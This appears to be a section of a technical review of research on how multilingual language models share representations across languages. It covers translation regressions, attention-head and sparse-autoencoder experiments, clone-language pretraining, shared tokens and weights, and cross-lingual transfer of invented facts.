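If a model reads any language into one shared space and writes any language from it, it needs no separate mechanism for translating Turkish into Hebrew. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, tested this idea on ordinary sentences. They predicted the quality t of translations from a source language S to a target language T using the model's competence l in each language:

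t = β₀ + β_S l_S + β_T l_T.

They measured translation quality with BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. They measured competence by the score on GlobalMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in many languages. For Llama-3.1-8B on 18 languages, the equation explained 73.9% of the variation in translation quality (R² = 0.739). Adding a term for the product l_S · l_T, which should matter if languages interact, raised this only to 74.1%. For Aya-23-8B, the figure was 51.0% with or without the extra term.

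The choice of competence measure makes a big difference. The ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones explained 29.4% for Llama, and the ability to predict text in the language explained 4.6%. Brinton and colleagues note that Llama already gets nearly full marks on the grammar test in many languages, which limits what the test can predict.

The product term is also a weak test for mechanisms specific to a language pair. It depends only on the two competence scores, so it can't represent a mechanism that works unusually well between, say, Spanish and Portuguese. A better test fits one free parameter for each language as a source and another for it as a target, then measures the remaining variation. For Llama, these parameters explain 93.2% of the variation, leaving 6.8% for noise and all pair-specific effects.

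Llama's average score varies 9.3 times as much across target languages as across source languages. Of the 93.2%, the target language therefore accounts for roughly 84 points and the source language for only about 9, so the remainder is small overall but not much smaller than the source language's share. Part of the target effect may come from BLEU, because matching word sequences is harder in some languages than in others. A model that translated everything through English would also give the same additive pattern.

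For 56 translation directions among eight languages, Brinton and colleagues also estimated how much each attention head contributes to the correct translation when the model has read the right source sentence rather than another one. In Llama, the heads with the largest effects were in layers 13 and 14, and some heads ranked among the top 20 in all 56 directions. Replacing the outputs of the ten most helpful heads with constant averages lowered BLEU about twice as much as doing the same to random heads in the same layers. It also weakened the model's preference for correct answers on GlobalMMLU more than replacing random heads did. The effect on grammar judgments was smaller.

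A removal experiment by Laiyk and colleagues appears to conflict with this result. Removing the direction of their translation vector from the hidden states made translation worse in many languages, but changed accuracy on other tests, including a version of the knowledge test in three languages, by no more than 2 percentage points. The two results are compatible if a head has several functions, because removing the whole head stops all of them, while removing one direction may stop only translation. The studies also used different models and measures, so this explanation is a guess.

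In their last experiment, Brinton and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B further training on either Xhosa–English sentence pairs or unpaired text that was 80% Xhosa. Its BLEU score for translating Xhosa to English rose from 16.84 to 24.88 with the pairs and to 24.81 with the unpaired text, so the unpaired text produced 99% of the gain from pairs. For a smaller model, TinyAya-3B, it produced 73%. This suggests that a model that already has shared representations can improve at translating a language mostly by getting better at the language itself. Brinton and colleagues leave open the possibility that a model needs translations during its original training to acquire those representations.

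### Features that look shared but are hard to swap

Bogdanov and Huang tested interchangeability more directly in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. For mathematics problems that a model had solved correctly in six languages, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active in both of two languages near the end of the written reasoning. They replaced the strengths of these features in one language with their strengths in the other and left the rest of the state unchanged. If the features are interchangeable, the model's prediction for the next token should hardly change.

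They repeated the test with a second autoencoder, whose training also rewarded it for giving similar features to the same problem in different languages. This made the features more alike across languages at nearly every layer, as measured by CKA. If similarity were a good guide to interchangeability, swaps should have become less disruptive at nearly every layer too. In fact, the disruption per swapped feature decreased in 39 of 78 layers:

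| Model | Features shared between languages, first autoencoder | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

A model can use the same features for two languages but need them at different strengths, as Gemma shows most clearly. Almost all its active features are the same across languages, yet swapping their strengths changed the top prediction in 18–63% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 9–18% in Llama. Gemma's swaps involve many more features, so we would expect more total damage, but the damage per feature was no smaller than in Llama.

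This doesn't refute the patching results or show that the model's own shared concepts fail to transfer, because both autoencoders describe the same unchanged model. The comparison shows that a researcher can make a description of the model look more language-neutral without finding parts that are interchangeable in the model. A swap between languages was less disruptive than a swap with a different problem in 12 of 14 tests, so the shared features do contain some information about the problem.

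Bogdanov and Huang's test also measured only the next token just before the model states its answer, and a change there does not necessarily change the answer. The test included only problems solved correctly in all six languages, which left about 60 for Llama and Phi.

### What patching single words leaves untested

A word patch succeeds if the model outputs the right word, which is a coarse test of meaning. States for the German "Brot" and the French "pain" could both make a model write "bread" even if one state is associated with dark rye loaves and the other with baguettes. Dumas and colleagues say they studied only simple concepts, not ones like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, for which many languages have no single word.

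Word-patching experiments also don't test how models represent combinations of words. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same concepts, and a model could share all of them across languages while representing who bit whom differently in each. Brinkmann and colleagues partly tested this by amplifying grammatical features, but making a noun plural is much simpler than representing a whole event. Qian and Scherrer patched states from whole texts, which is a closer test, though they scored the result by its overall similarity to the correct translation and by answers to reading questions.

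Sentences are harder to patch than words, partly because the answer has many tokens and a patched state may affect only some of them. *Translation Heads* (2026) therefore gives the model the beginning of the correct translation and patches at a chosen token within it. It uses contrasting prompts to search separately for heads that identify the target language and heads that make the translation equivalent to the source sentence. Laiyk and colleagues report that it finds a small set of heads for each. This extends the separation of language and content from words to sentences, but finding the heads that matter for a sentence's content does not show that the content has the same form in every language.

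Tests on single words may also understate how much a model shares between languages. Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs with their translations by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, report that this overlap grows with the length of the text. Because longer texts might activate more features by accident, they compared only the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. The last sentences usually had more features in common than the first. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences had fewer in common, which is hard to explain by accidental activity. A word on its own, or in a list of word pairs, lacks the context that seems to bring the two languages closer together.

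## Training experiments on shared tokens and shared structure

Researchers can examine a trained model to see what it shares between languages, but not what caused the sharing. To find the cause, they train new models from scratch and change one factor at a time. This is hard to do with natural languages because they differ in many ways at once. Spanish and Hindi, for example, differ in script, grammar, vocabulary and the subjects their texts cover.

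### Clone languages

K and colleagues isolated the effect of shared word pieces by making a copy of English. They added a large constant to the Unicode number of every character in the English Wikipedia. The resulting language, "Fake-English", has no character in common with any other Wikipedia, but its grammar, word order, word frequencies and subject matter are exactly those of English. The network can't undo the shift, because it receives only an arbitrary index for each word piece. A model trained on Fake-English and Spanish therefore differs from one trained on English and Spanish only in that its languages share no word pieces.

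They trained bilingual encoders of this kind, trained them further on a task in English or its clone, and then tested them in the other language. The tasks were XNLI, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, and named-entity recognition (NER), where the model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. NER is scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is lower when the model misses names or marks text incorrectly.

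| Test | English | Fake-English | Fake-English, both languages scrambled | Fake-English, target text reduced to word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 62.5 | 35.4 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 43.1 | 36.3 |
| XNLI, Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 53.6 | 34.4 |
| NER, Spanish | 61.9 | 62.6 | 39.4 | 15.0 |
| NER, Hindi | 61.6 | 62.9 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| NER, Russian | 57.1 | 54.2 | 16.3 | 5.7 |

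Removing all shared word pieces lowered XNLI scores by at most 1.4 points. On NER, only the drop for Russian was statistically significant. Transfer between Fake-English and English was almost perfect. A model that learned XNLI in Fake-English scored 78.0% in Fake-English and 77.5% in English. Transfer in these encoders therefore does not depend mainly on shared word pieces, contrary to what Pires and colleagues had conjectured about mBERT.

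However, good transfer on XNLI does not require translations to lie close together. Each XNLI item is a pair of sentences, normally in the same language, but K and colleagues also tested mixed pairs. Accuracy was 78.5% with both sentences in Fake-English and 70.9% with both in Spanish, but only 57.9% when the first was in Fake-English and the second in Spanish. If the two languages shared one space, a mixed pair should be about as easy as a Spanish pair. K and colleagues suggest that the model may decide by matching words or phrases between the two sentences. It could do this the same way within each language, even if Spanish words were far from their English translations. XNLI transfer is therefore weaker evidence of co-location than sentence retrieval is.

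### Scrambled and reversed word order

In the scrambling experiment, K and colleagues swapped pairs of word pieces within each sentence, in both languages, throughout pretraining. This changed the order of the word pieces but not which ones appeared together in a sentence. It reduced transfer far more than removing overlap had, and Hindi NER performance almost collapsed. But XNLI accuracy in Spanish was still 62.5%, so co-occurrence within sentences seems to be enough for a good deal of transfer.

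Scrambling probably also makes the model worse at any task in any language, because the model has never seen a normal sentence. The study doesn't report source-language scores for the scrambled models, so its results can't separate this general damage from a loss of transfer. The difference between XNLI and NER may partly come from how the models were trained for each task. For XNLI, the whole encoder received further training on sentences in normal order, which could repair some of the damage. For NER, a separate tagger learned from the encoder's vectors.

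The word-frequency test has the same limitation. Its target-language text consisted of random words sampled at their real frequencies, and accuracy fell almost to chance. Word frequencies alone are clearly not enough for good accuracy, but a model that has seen only random strings of Spanish words can hardly understand Spanish, so it would score poorly however well the two languages were aligned.

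Dufter and Schütze trained a small encoder on English Bible text and a clone of it with the word order of every sentence reversed. The reversal lowered their matching score for the two languages from .70 to .01, although the model predicted held-out text just as well.

Reversal is more disruptive than scrambling, even though it keeps neighbouring words together. Scrambling leaves both languages equally disordered, so they still resemble each other, while reversal gives them opposite word orders. Dufter and Schütze suspect that BERT's position embeddings cause the problem. The first word of an English sentence corresponds to the last word of its reversed clone, whose position number depends on the sentence's length. They suggest that a network that encodes the distances between words, rather than absolute positions, might handle reversal better.

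They got a similar result with real languages. An encoder trained on the English, German and Hindi Wikipedias transferred XNLI to German with 57% accuracy, which fell to 41% when the German text was reversed. Accuracy in Hindi, which they did not reverse, hardly changed.

### Shared weights

Wu and colleagues asked how much of the network two languages need to share. They trained eight-layer encoders on English paired with French, Russian or Chinese, and gave each language its own copy of some parts. After further training on English XNLI, the encoders had the following accuracy in the other languages.

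| Difference from the standard model | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
| No shared word pieces | 72.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| Separate embeddings and output layer | 72.7 | 63.6 | 60.8 |
| Separate embeddings, output layer and layers 1–3 | 69.2 | 61.7 | 56.4 |
| Separate layers 1–6, shared embeddings | 61.9 | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| Separate embeddings, output layer and layers 1–6 | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 |

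The most informative models share embeddings but have separate lower layers. Their Chinese accuracy is close to chance even though they have anchor tokens, while models with shared layers and no anchors reach 67.7%. Shared weights therefore matter much more than shared tokens in these encoders. Some of the drop may come from the procedure, because language-specific layers stayed fixed during training on XNLI, so models with six separate layers had only two adjustable ones.

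Shared weights can pull two languages together because a training step on one also affects the other. Suppose a step on English text changes the shared weights by −ηg_E, where g_E is the gradient of the English loss and η is the step size. To a first approximation, the loss on French then changes by

−η (g_E · g_F),

where g_F is the gradient of the French loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, English text also trains the network on French. This is more likely when the shared layers receive similar vectors for similar words, because the same adjustment then helps in both languages. The formula describes how sharing could reinforce itself once it has begun. It does not explain how it begins, since the embeddings of "dog" and "chien" start out as unrelated random vectors.

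Anchors could help languages start to align, and translations make especially good anchors. Wu and colleagues created extra anchors by replacing some words in the training text with dictionary translations. XNLI accuracy in Chinese rose from 68.9% with only natural anchors to 72.1% with the extra ones, but accuracy in French did not improve. Extra anchors may help less when languages are already similar.

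They also tested whether the texts have to come from the same kind of source. When the English text came from Wikipedia and the text in other languages came from the wider web, average scores fell by 1.4 points on XNLI and 6.2 on NER. They note that the NER drop may be exaggerated, since most of the NER test data came from Wikipedia.

### Limited capacity and less obvious anchors

Removing every shared word piece still leaves other things in common between two languages in an encoder. Dufter and Schütze looked for them with a network of less than a million parameters, which they could train in under 40 minutes on the New Testament and its clone. The two vocabularies were separate from the start. They then removed three other links:

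| Change | Small network | Oversized network |
|---|---|---|
| None | .70 | .58 |
| Separate position embeddings | .30 | .01 |
| Separate special tokens | .66 | not reported |
| No random replacement of words | .68 | not reported |
| All three | .12 | .00 |

Shared position embeddings probably help because the network adds the same vector to the fifth word of a sentence in either language. If it learns from English to look at the previous word, it can immediately do the same in the clone. With separate position embeddings, it would have to learn this twice or discover that the two sets of positions correspond.

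The mask marker fills about 12% of positions, where the network starts from the same vector in both languages. Random replacement is a weaker link, affecting 1.5% of positions. With two vocabularies of equal size, about half of the replacements come from the wrong language, so English words occasionally appear next to words from the clone. Removing either link alone had little effect. Removing them mattered when the two languages also had separate position embeddings, so the links seem to be partly interchangeable.

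Limited capacity, by contrast, encourages the network to use one solution for both languages but provides no information about which words correspond. Dufter and Schütze support this explanation with the timing of the alignment. In the small network, the languages aligned while predictions of new text were still improving. In the oversized one, most of the alignment came only after the network had started to overfit, improving on the training text while getting worse on new text.

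K and colleagues found no such penalty for size. Their encoder's accuracy on Russian was 65.7% with 133 million parameters and 65.4% with 283 million. The two results may be compatible, because whether a network is too large depends on how much text it is trained on. Dufter and Schütze used 228,000 words, while K and colleagues used up to a gigabyte per language. Depth mattered more than size in K and colleagues' experiments. With about the same number of parameters, the gap between Fake-English and Russian was 21.6 points in a one-layer network and 11.3 points in a 24-layer one. Several layers of shared processing therefore seem to help, but a small network is not better in general.

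The training texts matter too. When English and its clone received different halves of the New Testament, the score fell from .70 to .25. The small size of the corpus may explain this drop, so the result does not necessarily contradict Leino and Tiedemann's finding that alignment does not need translated text. Splitting the corpus left each language with only about 114,000 words, and the model also became much worse at predicting text. With so little text, a word's typical contexts may differ a lot between the two halves by chance.

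Dufter and Schütze conclude that limited size, shared positions, shared special tokens and random replacement are together necessary for BERT to become multilingual. They tested the last three on Wikipedia text, using an encoder with a separate vocabulary for each language. Removing all three lowered XNLI accuracy from 57% to 37% in German and from 45% to 38% in Hindi. But "necessary" is too strong, because Wu and colleagues trained encoders with separate embeddings that also lacked these three features and still reached 61–73%. The two studies used different languages and different amounts of training, which may be why one set of models aligned languages without these features and the other did not.

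### Removing shared tokens from decoders

By 2020 the evidence suggested that overlapping vocabulary hardly mattered. Kallini and colleagues tested this again in 2025 with decoders. They paired English with six other languages and trained four models for each pair on the same text, tokenized the same way. The four models differed only in which tokens were treated as the same token in both languages.

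To separate useful anchors from misleading ones, they used XLM-R to compare each shared token's typical vector in the two languages. They put the half of the tokens with the most similar vectors in one set and the rest in another. After further training on English XNLI data, accuracy in the second language was as follows.

| Second language | All overlap | Similar meanings only | Dissimilar meanings only | No overlap |
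|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without overlap, every model scored much closer to chance. Accuracy in English stayed between 75% and 78%, so the models had learned the task and failed only to transfer it to other languages. A question-answering test showed the same pattern.

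For Spanish and German, it made little difference which half of the tokens the languages shared. For Chinese and Arabic, sharing tokens with similar meanings clearly worked better than sharing tokens with dissimilar meanings. The similar-meaning tokens were often English words that writers had mixed into their sentences, so these "anchors" are partly real code-switching. Frequency cannot explain their advantage, since in Chinese, for example, they made up 9% of the running text and the dissimilar-meaning tokens made up 19%.

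Even misleading anchors were better than none. A token such as "pie" may do some harm as a false translation, but it still links the two languages, which could be enough for training on one to start helping the other. Kallini and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so small differences between columns may be due to chance, but the collapse without overlap is far too large and consistent to be explained that way.

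The models without shared tokens were still partly aligned. Tokens with similar meanings had more similar vectors across the languages than other tokens did, by 0.5 to 1 standard deviation, compared with 1.3 to 2.5 when all tokens were shared. A decoder can therefore learn some correspondence between languages from their structure alone, but in these models it was too weak to support transfer.

#### Clones in decoders

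The failure also occurs between a language and its clone, so differences between languages are not its cause. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained decoders on English books and a clone of English that differed only in its token identities. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. With 1.2 billion tokens split evenly between the two languages, perplexity was 26.1 in each. A model trained on only one half of the text reached 25.3, so two separate models would have done better than the shared one.

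The result changed when the clone made up only a tenth of the text. The model's perplexity on the clone was then 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on that tenth alone. This is because training on English now also helped with the clone. The average cosine between the gradients for the same sentence in English and in the clone was 0.53, up from 0.07 with an even split. Perhaps the network had by then learned ways of processing English, and adapting them to the small amount of clone text was easier than learning new ones.

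Sharing also increased when Schäfer and colleagues trained on equal amounts of ten clones, as we would expect if limited capacity leads a network to share more when it has more languages to store. But imbalance also had a stronger effect in a larger model, which is harder to explain by a shortage of capacity. With English and French, an uneven split still helped the rarer language, but its internal representations were no better aligned with those of the other language. Imbalance may therefore matter less for real languages than for clones.

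Sharing even a small part of the vocabulary between the clones improved perplexity considerably. A different kind of experiment helps explain how a few anchors can have such a large effect. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model carries over from one language to the next the rule that a verb agrees with its subject rather than the nearest noun, as in "the letters from the lawyer are". They trained a small decoder on a first language with or without sentences that reveal this rule. They then froze its layers and trained the embeddings on English text with all such sentences removed.

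In the simplest case, the first language was also English. Seeing the revealing sentences in that language raised accuracy on the agreement test by 5.5 points when the two vocabularies were the same. The gain was 5.8 points with just 1,000 shared tokens, but only 0.8 points with separate vocabularies, even though the grammar was identical. Early in the second stage, the model with 1,000 shared tokens behaved like the one with none, but it later caught up with the model whose vocabularies were the same. The anchor hypothesis predicts this delay if the influence of shared tokens spreads gradually to the rest of the vocabulary.

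The effects were small. Accuracy was at most about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The pattern was the same but weaker when German was the first language, and there was almost no transfer when Japanese was. The layers were fixed and only the embeddings could adapt, so the results may not hold for a model that learns both languages together.

Starting with the right correspondence between tokens doesn't solve the problem either. In an experiment with two clones of English, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) gave each pair of matching tokens identical embeddings at the start, but training drove them apart. The embeddings receive different updates because the matching tokens occur in different sentences. A shared token avoids this because it has only one embedding.

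Sharing tokens across languages can help a model even when the words differ in meaning. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) found that in Dutch–English decoders, words spelled the same in both languages became easier to predict when they shared an embedding, whether or not they meant the same thing. Most of this advantage came from frequency, because a shared word gets training from both languages.

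### Why encoders and decoders give different answers

The task does not explain the conflict, because K and colleagues and Kallini and colleagues both used XNLI. The general quality of the models does not explain it either. With normal overlap, the encoder scored 72.3% in Spanish and the decoder 74.6%, and both have twelve layers. The decoders even had the more favourable text, since it came from a collection of translated sentences.

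The most likely cause is the difference in how encoders and decoders are trained. In an encoder, most predictions start from the mask marker, which is usually the same in both languages. A decoder has neither a mask marker nor random replacements, so in the models without overlap, every prediction started from a token that belonged to only one language. The "no overlap" condition was therefore stricter in the decoders than in most encoder experiments.

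But this can't be the whole explanation, because giving each language its own special tokens had little effect by itself in the small encoders, and the encoders with separate embeddings still transferred well. Something else about predicting words from both sides may help to align languages. Testing this would require training an encoder and a decoder on the same text with exactly the same things shared across languages, which none of these studies did.

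More training does not seem to be the explanation, although K and colleagues trained for 2 million steps and Kallini and colleagues for 100,000, with larger batches. When the decoders' languages had no overlap, the similarity between them changed little during training. In the cloned decoders with an even split, the shared model fell further behind separate ones as training went on.

The choice of measure also affects how important anchors appear. XNLI tests whether a skill learned in English works in another language, while perplexity tests whether English text makes the model better at predicting the other language, which is harder to achieve. Von Rad and colleagues measured prediction loss in decoders with ordinary overlapping vocabularies. Adding English text lowered the loss for French, left it about the same for German, and raised it for Arabic and Chinese. Shared tokens therefore do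 not guarantee that training on one language will improve prediction in another.

The experiments suggest that an encoder can align two languages with no word pieces in common if it processes both with the same layers. Small decoders trained on equal amounts of two languages mostly fail to align them without shared tokens, but a limited number of shared tokens helps greatly. This failure is rare in practice because almost all real multilingual models have overlapping vocabularies. It means, though, that similar structure alone does not reliably align two languages.

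### What counts as structure

K and colleagues removed the shared word pieces and attributed whatever transfer remained to structure, a term they admit is loosely defined. Two later studies tried to be more specific and reached different answers.

Deshpande and colleagues made altered versions of English, French, Arabic and Hindi. When they changed only the script, transfer was about as good as training directly on the altered language. When they also changed the word order, the lack of shared subwords lowered part-of-speech tagging scores by more than 40 F1 points. So the small effect of subword overlap in earlier experiments holds for languages with similar word order, but real languages with different scripts often differ in word order too.

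Across their models, the best predictor of transfer was how closely the embeddings of matching words were aligned, with a rank correlation of 0.94 on XNLI. Alignment is a property of the trained model rather than of the languages, and it may cause transfer, or the same conditions may produce both. In the decoders of von Rad and colleagues, better alignment brought no extra transfer, which is a reason for caution. However, von Rad and colleagues measured sentence vectors and prediction loss rather than word embeddings and tasks, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

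*Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models* (2022) argues that "word order" combines constituent order, such as whether the object comes before or after the verb, with composition, meaning which words group into phrases and clauses, regardless of their order. The study adds word co-occurrence as a third property and concludes that composition matters most.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the reversed clone, where alignment disappears even though phrases stay together and words keep the same neighbors. The size of the change may explain the difference. Moving the verb after its object affects a few positions in a sentence, while reversal affects nearly all of them, and an encoder with absolute position embeddings may still align the languages after the first change but not the second. If so, the importance of word order depends partly on how the network represents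 position, and no ranking of structural properties will hold for every architecture.

The properties are also hard to change one at a time. Scrambling a sentence changes its word order and also breaks up its phrases. Reducing text to word frequencies removes order, phrases and co-occurrence together. A model can detect co-occurrence only with enough text and context, which may be why Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) found in *What makes multilingual BERT multilingual?* that cross-lingual ability requires a large amount of data and a long context window.

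Co-occurrence also depends on what people write about. Deshpande and colleagues found that using texts from similar rather than different sources for the two languages improved NER by up to 17 points. An encyclopedia and a news site in the same language share a grammar, but their words co-occur differently. A definition of structure that includes co-occurrence therefore includes some of the content of the texts. Experiments with clone languages cannot separate grammar from content, because Fake-English shares both with English.

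## Whether knowledge learned in one language is available in another

If a model represents the content of English and Arabic text in the same way, a fact it learned from English text should help it answer a question in Arabic. This is hard to test in existing models because their training text is so large that nobody can count how often a fact appeared in each language. A model that names the capital of France in both languages may have learned it separately in each.

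In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues got around this problem by inventing 2,048 facts, for example that "Arqous" is a spice made from celery stalks. They added these facts to the training text of new models at known rates.

### What a foreign exposure is worth

For each fact, Gaber and colleagues generated 200 to 300 short passages per language, in the style of blog posts, advertisements or forum replies. They also generated five multiple-choice questions per language and kept them out of training. They spelled the invented names in each language's own script, so the English and Arabic versions had no tokens in common.

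They divided the facts into 16 groups. Each group had its own combination of exposures, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 passages in language A and the same choice in language B. They then fitted the equation

accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B,

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures to a fact in the two languages. The score for transfer from B to A is 100 × β_B / β_A. It divides the accuracy gained per foreign exposure by the accuracy gained per native exposure.

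Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of English questions about facts it has never seen. After 1,000 exposures to those facts in English, it answers 90% correctly, a gain of 50 points. After 1,000 exposures in Arabic and none in English, it answers 45% correctly, a gain of 5 points. The score is the Arabic gain divided by the English gain, or 10%. A score of 100% would mean that the language of exposure makes no difference.

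The real gap was much larger. In a model with 360 million parameters, 1,000 English exposures raised fitted English accuracy by 49 points, while 1,000 Arabic exposures raised it by 0.3 points. Averaged over both directions, the score was 0.9% for this pair, 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 7 billion parameters.

The Arabic text helped the small model predict English. The model's perplexity on English was 19.5, compared with 20.5 for a model trained on the English half alone. But it could recall in English almost none of the facts it had seen only in Arabic.

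These scores are imprecise. The 0.9% score has a 95% interval of −5.5% to 7.4%, and each score comes from a single training run, so the larger model's higher score could be noise. But all the scores are near the bottom of the scale.

### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in grammar, script and subject matter, and any of these might prevent a model from using facts learned in one language when working in the other. Gaber and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with English and a clone of it. The score was −2.6% in the small model and −1.5% in the large one, which they treat as indistinguishable from zero. It was still −0.1% when the two copies had identical training text apart from the invented facts.

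To find out why, they compared the embeddings of about 36,000 common tokens with those of the matching tokens in the clone. They used the method of Gröger and colleagues to correct the similarity scores for chance, so 0 is the chance level and 1 means identical.

| Small model of English and its clone | Transfer score | CKA | Cosine of matching tokens | Cosine after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
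| Ordinary training | −2.6% | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Words of both copies mixed in 60% of documents | 71.8% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Matching tokens start with identical embeddings | 78.6% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

After ordinary training, the two sets of embeddings had similar shapes, as measured by CKA. But the embedding of "dog" was no closer to that of its copy than expected by chance. A linear map fitted on 80% of the pairs recovered much of the correspondence for the other 20%. The two sets' shapes were about as similar as those of embeddings from separate training runs, so training both copies in one network had not visibly brought them together.

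In the other two models, matching tokens had similar embeddings, and facts learned in one language were available in another. Training pulls apart embeddings that start out identical, but these stayed close, with a cosine similarity of 0.94.

The analysis covers only the token embeddings. The middle layers might bring the copies closer together than they are in the embeddings, but if so, this was not enough for the model to recall a fact from the other copy.

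### Repairing the gap with shared tokens

Gaber and colleagues next forced each pair of matching tokens to share part of their embeddings throughout training. The transfer score between the two copies was 8.6% when the tokens shared 20% of their embedding dimensions, 82.7% when they shared 50%, and 95.8% when they shared 90%.

Sharing a few tokens completely also worked well. When the copies shared only their 2% most frequent tokens, which make up half of the text, the score was 59.9%. The frequency of the shared tokens seems to matter more than their number. Sharing 8% of the vocabulary gave a score of 66.9% when those tokens covered 69% of the text, but 51.7% when they covered 47%.

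Arabic and English have no such ready-made pairs, so the researchers made some with a dictionary of 11 million Arabic word forms. They replaced each Arabic word with an English one and kept the Arabic word order and grammar. The Arabic for "The small boy used a dictionary" becomes "used the boy the small dictionary". When several Arabic words have the same translation, the researchers added numbers to distinguish them ("dog", "dog1"), so the original text can be recovered exactly.

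| Second language | Own tokens | English tokens, correct dictionary | English tokens, shuffled dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, small model | 0.9% | 12.6% | 3.0% |
| Russian, small model | 1.9% | 23.3% | 3.6% |
| Arabic, large model | 5.9% | 12.5% | not reported |

Shuffling the dictionary, which gives Arabic the same English tokens with the wrong meanings, removes most of the benefit. Writing Arabic in Latin letters without translating it gave −0.3%. Scrambling the token assignments in a clone with the same vocabulary as the original gave −2.6%.

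This seems to conflict with Kallini and colleagues' finding that even shared tokens with dissimilar meanings helped transfer in their decoders. But their "dissimilar" tokens were only the less similar half of the tokens shared by two real languages, and many probably still had related meanings. In the scrambled clone, practically every token means something different from the same token in the original language.

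Tokens are only part of the explanation. Translated Arabic stays below 13%, while two copies of English with fully shared tokens would score 100% by definition. When the researchers replaced only the Arabic words that match a single English token, the score was 1.6%, compared with 51.7% when the two copies of English shared those same tokens. Dictionary errors, differences in grammar and words with no exact equivalent could all contribute to the gap.

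The percentages also depend on the equation's assumption that accuracy rises in a straight line with the number of exposures. Accuracy rises steeply over the first few exposures and then flattens out. A curved equation fits the results better and reduces the 12.6% for translated Arabic to 0.49%. On that estimate, 1,000 exposures in one language improve accuracy in the other about as much as five native exposures would, because a handful of native exposures produces a large gain. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the curved equation does not estimate the value of a foreign exposure reliably. The two equations mostly rank the conditions in the same order, but the absolute size of the improvement is uncertain.

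### Performing a task and recalling a fact

K and colleagues had found almost perfect transfer between English and a clone of it when they tested whether a model could judge if one sentence follows from another. Two plausible reasons could explain why Gaber and colleagues found no transfer.

One difference between the studies is the type of training. K and colleagues used an encoder, whose mask marker links the two languages, while Gaber and colleagues used decoders, which have no such link. The decoders of Kallini and colleagues transferred poorly without shared tokens even on the sentence task, so the type of training alone could explain much of the conflict.

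The other reason is that recalling a fact requires more than performing a task. In the sentence task, the input contains everything the model needs, so it can compare sentences the same way in both languages without connecting "dog" to its copy. To answer a question about Arqous in the clone, it has to connect the clone's tokens for "Arqous" with a name it was trained on only in English, and then connect "celery" with the clone's word for it.

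An encoder trained on the invented facts would show how much each reason matters. None of these studies trained one.

### Better alignment without better transfer

If poor alignment caused poor transfer, improving alignment should improve transfer. Von Rad and colleagues tested this with 39 one-billion-parameter decoders. Each was trained on English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese alone, or on English and one of the others. Every tokenizer had a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, but it covered 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. A tokenizer that covers fewer languages can include more whole words from each.

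This raised alignment substantially in layers 0 to 8, as measured by MEXA. To measure transfer, they compared a bilingual model with a monolingual one that had seen the same amount of the target language:

transfer = (L_mono − L_bi) / L_mono,

where L is the loss on new text in that language. If the loss is 0.80 for the monolingual model and 0.78 for the bilingual one, transfer is 2.5%. A negative value means that the second language did harm.

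| Languages covered by the tokenizer | Transfer from English to the other language | Transfer to English |
|---|---|---|
| 419 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

The differences between tokenizers are small, and neither column shows a statistically significant effect. The language pair mattered far more.

However, alignment in layers 9 to 15 was already high with every tokenizer. If transfer depends mainly on those layers, the experiment hardly changed the alignment that matters. Loss on ordinary text is also a poor measure of whether facts transfer between languages, as shown by how English perplexity improved in Gaber and colleagues' models.

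Von Rad and colleagues tested individual real facts that a model answered correctly in both languages. For each fact, they found the 100 neurons that contributed most to the answer in each language and set them to zero. For example, zeroing a fact's French neurons might lower the log-probability of the French answer by 6, while zeroing an unrelated fact's French neurons lowers it by 4, so the damage specific to the fact is 2. If zeroing the fact's English neurons lowers the log-probability of the same French answer by 5, and zeroing an unrelated fact's English neurons lowers it by 4, the specific damage is 1. The ratio of the specific damage from the English neurons to that from the French neurons is then 0.5.

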